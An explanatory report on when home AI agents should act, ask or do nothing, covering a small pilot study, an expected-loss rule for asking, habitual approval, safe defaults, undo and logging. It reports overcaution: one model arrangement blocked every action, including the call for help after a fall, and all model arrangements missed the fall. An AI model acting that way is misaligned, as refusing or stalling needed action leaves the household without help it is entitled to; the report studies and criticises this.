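In those tests, somebody has made a request, but an agent with a camera and a microphone also has to work out whether anyone is talking to it. Zhang and colleagues built PromptShield Home, the small pilot mentioned earlier, to test this. Researchers acted out 17 scored scenes in a home, each with an action the agent could take, such as turning off a light or sending an emergency alert.

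In each of 17 scenes, the agent could act, do nothing or ask the user. In 14 of them it should not have acted, because people were talking to each other, a television was playing what sounded like an order, or somebody was doing a yoga pose that resembled a fall. The other three scenes were a real fall and two clear commands.

Zhang and colleagues compared nine arrangements of language models with simple detectors that react to a wake word, a body position or text on a screen. Most of the models were vision models, and one 7-billion-parameter model also processed the sound directly. Three of the arrangements combined several answers or models through a vote, specialist roles or a final judge.

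| Arrangement | Acted wrongly (of 14) | Acted when it should (of 3) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 | 17.6% |
| A rule that never acts | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| 30B vision model, video only | 0 | 0 | 76.5% |
| The same, with a description of the scene | 1 | 0 | 70.6% |
| The same, with a transcript of the speech | 4 | 0 | 58.8% |
| 7B model with sound, three prompts | 0 or 1 | 0 | 5.9% to 17.6% |
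| Vote among three answers | 1 | 0 | 70.6% |
| Three specialist roles | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| A judge over two models | 1 | 1 | 64.7% |

Accuracy is misleading here because most scenes needed no action. An agent that never acts would be right in 14 of the 17 scenes (82.4%), and no arrangement did better. The three specialist roles matched that score by blocking every action, including the call for help after the fall. In a real home, where emergencies are far rarer than one scene in 17, an agent that never acts would score even higher. Zhang and colleagues therefore report two rates, one for acting when the agent shouldn't and one for acting when it should.

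Eight of the nine model arrangements completed no genuine command, and all nine missed the fall. The 7-billion-parameter model asked the user what to do, but someone unconscious on the floor can't answer. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one of its tests five times, its decision changed in 16 of the 17 scenes, so its questions were not a sign of caution.

They suggest combining the two approaches, because a perfect choice between the detectors and the vision model would be right in 16 of 17 scenes. That number is little evidence for combining them, because the detectors always act and the vision model never does, so choosing correctly between them is the same problem as deciding whether to act. More specifically, they propose a sensitive fall sensor with a language model that filters out false alarms. With the vision models they tested, the filter would have cancelled the one real alarm.

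The sample is also tiny. A system that completes 60% of genuine commands would still fail all three in the sample about 6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues wrote down what a typical detector would do instead of running real ones, and every scene contained something that would set one off. The main vision model is also too large for a hub. The pilot is good evidence that accuracy alone is the wrong measure, but weak evidence about how often any particular agent would miss a fall.

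### A rule for asking

The agent needs to weigh the harm of a wrong action against the nuisance of a question. Let p be the chance that the household wants the action, L the loss if it doesn't, and c the cost of asking. Acting without asking has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Asking costs c, if somebody answers correctly. The agent should therefore act unasked only when

(1 − p)L ≤ c

or, put another way, when the chance of error is no more than c ÷ L. Take a wrongly switched light as one unit of loss, and suppose that five questions are as annoying as one such mistake, so c = 0.2. The other losses below are rough guesses that a family could change.

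| Action | Loss if unwanted (L) | Highest chance of error without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on a light | 1 | 20% |
| Raise the heating by a degree | 5 | 4% |
| Lock the front door | 10 | 2% |
| Turn on the oven | 200 | 0.1% |
| Unlock the front door | 1,000 | 0.02% |

The loss also depends on the situation. Turning on the oven is much less dangerous while somebody is cooking than when the house is empty.

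With this rule, the agent can respond to "It's freezing in here" without asking a question first. The boiler is the only heater in the example home, so the agent can raise the temperature by one degree, and the adult can ask for more. CapLite would have to ask first.

An agent that carries out 40 actions a day with an error rate of 0.5% makes 73 mistakes a year (40 × 365 × 0.005). Most families would put up with them if they all involved lights. If two of the 40 daily actions involve the lock, the family can expect three or four wrong lock commands a year. On this scale, one unwanted unlocking is as bad as nearly 14 years of mistakes with lights. The local models described above had error rates well over 0.5%, although many of their test requests were harder than ordinary household ones.

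The rule needs p to be well calibrated. If the agent is 90% confident in each of 100 actions, the household should want about 90 of them. Trail calculates its confidence by multiplying the probabilities that it has the right room, device and operation. If these are 95%, 90% and 90%, its overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 77%, which is slightly too low to switch a light without asking.

Trail would act anyway, because it refuses only when its confidence is below 27%. Masood and colleagues chose that threshold using test requests, and their accuracy measure penalizes an unnecessary refusal as much as a wrong unlocking. Trail also uses the same threshold for every device, but a household version should have a separate one for each type of action.

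In practice, the agent should always ask before unlocking the door, because even careful testing wouldn't justify letting it act on its own. Masood and colleagues checked calibration on about 3,500 decisions. A model that made no mistakes in that many tests could still have a true error rate of nearly 0.09%, over four times the 0.02% limit for the lock. Showing that the rate is below the limit would take about 15,000 tests without an error, all of them similar to the requests in that home.

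**Does anybody answer?** An unanswered question can cost more than a wrong action. Let q be the chance that somebody answers in time, and M the loss if the household wants an action and doesn't get it. If silence means no, the three choices cost:

- acting: (1 − p)L
- asking: c + (1 − q)pM
- doing nothing: pM

Suppose a sensor reports a possible fall, with a 30% chance that it is real. A false call to a relative does 5 units of harm, a missed fall does 1,000, and the person on the floor has a 10% chance of answering. Now suppose the agent is 98% sure that it should unlock the door for somebody outside. A wrong unlocking does 1,000 units of harm, leaving the person outside does 10, and there is a 50% chance that an adult answers.

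| Situation | Act | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible fall | 3.5 | 270.2 | 300 |
| Person at the door | 20 | 5.1 | 9.8 |

The agent should call the relative about the fall. It could first announce the call and give the person 30 seconds to cancel, then go ahead if they don't respond. It should ask about the door, and must not operate the lock unless it gets a yes.

### When people say yes out of habit

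Asking for confirmation prevents a mistake only if the person thinks before answering. If h is the chance that they approve an unwanted action without noticing, the expected loss from asking is c + h(1 − p)L, where c is the burden of the interruption, p is the chance that the action is right, and L is the loss if it is wrong. For an unlock command that is 99% likely to be right, with c = 0.2 and L = 1,000, acting without asking has an expected loss of 10. Asking reduces this to 0.2 if the person always pays attention, but only to 9.2 if they approve nine out of ten mistakes.

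When an agent is usually right, people naturally get into the habit of approving its requests. If its error rate is 0.5%, a person who taps "yes" every time gives the correct answer 199 times out of 200. If the agent asks about the lock twice a day, about 100 days pass between mistakes, which is long enough for the family to get used to saying yes.

Under this formula, asking becomes less worthwhile as h rises, so a simple optimiser would start to act without asking. That might be reasonable for a light, but for a lock, the right response is to make approval harder to give by accident.

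The agent should start by asking for confirmation less often. People are more likely to read its questions if it asks only about the lock, the oven and a few unclear requests. If it asks about 40 actions a day, they may not notice the question about the lock. It can also ask questions that can't be answered with "yes", such as "Hall or kitchen?" instead of "Shall I turn off the hall light?", so that the person has to choose. For the lock, the family could type a code, which takes more thought than tapping the screen.

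None of this removes the problem, and the value of h in a real home is hard to guess. With the family's consent, a maker could estimate it by occasionally asking them to approve an action nobody wanted, without carrying it out if they say yes. If people approve many of these test requests, the maker shouldn't describe confirmation as a safeguard.

### Safe defaults, undo and manual control

Each appliance needs its own sensible default for when it receives no signal from the hub. Turning everything off is a poor general rule because, for example, it would ruin the food in a freezer on a smart plug.

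| Device | If the hub stops responding | After a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler | The thermostat follows its own schedule and keeps the house above a set minimum | It goes back to that schedule |
| Oven | Its own timer turns it off | It stays off until somebody presses a button |
| Front-door lock | The key, the keypad and the inside handle still work | It stays locked from outside |
| Lights | The wall switches still work | They stay off at night |

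Changes the agent makes without being asked can also be limited in size. If it can raise the heating by only one degree at a time, a choice like Trail's 26 degrees becomes 22, and the adult can ask for another degree.

An undo command reduces the harm from some mistakes. The hub records a device's current setting before each command and restores it, without using the model, when someone says "undo". If this removes 80% of the harm from a wrong heating change, L falls from 5 to 1, and the agent can accept a 20% chance of error instead of 4%. Undo helps much less with an unlocked door, because a burglar may already be inside when the hub locks it again. It also can't recall a message or restore a deleted recording.

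Undoing a command can be dangerous, because it may mean unlocking a door or turning on an oven. The hub should check a reversal as it would any new command. It should also leave a device alone if somebody has changed it by hand since the original command, because the recorded setting is out of date.

People can use a log to find the cause of a mistake. For each action, it should record the exact request, the device states the model received, the command, any approval, and the state the appliance reported afterwards. Someone could then see, for example, that the agent turned the boiler up because it had an old temperature reading. Zhou recommends similar records for requests to outside services.

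The hub can also use the log to check whether its confidence is justified. Suppose the family reverses eight of the last 100 heating changes that the agent made without asking. The error rate is then about 8%, twice the limit in the table, so the hub should start asking before it changes the heating. The count is only a rough guide, because people don't correct every mistake and sometimes they just change their minds. The hub should restart the count from zero after each model update, since an update can change behaviour in ways the household doesn't expect.

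A manual change should override the agent for a fixed time. If an adult turns the heating down at the dial, the agent shouldn't raise it again five minutes later because an automation sets the hall to 20 degrees. A two-hour pause would be reasonable for heating. The pause has to be enforced by ordinary software or the thermostat, since a small model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt.

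Some functions should never depend on the model. Without it, smoke and carbon monoxide alarms must still sound, the boiler must still protect itself against frost, the oven's thermal cut-out must still work, and the inside handle must still open the front door. According to Zhou, Home Assistant's official updates describe keeping generative models out of critical tasks.

Speed is one reason for this. In tests by Kasnesis and colleagues, Qwen3.5 4B took an average of 6 seconds to produce a device command on a machine with 128 GB of memory. More importantly, a model can fail to raise the alarm in an emergency, as every model arrangement did with the fall.

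The agent can still supplement the alarms in an emergency. When the smoke alarm goes off, the agent can turn on the lights, tell the family which room the smoke is in and send a message to a neighbour. If it fails, the alarm still wakes everybody up. A fall sensor should also work without the agent, through a direct connection to a relative or a care service. The agent may add details to the message, but only a person should be able to cancel it.
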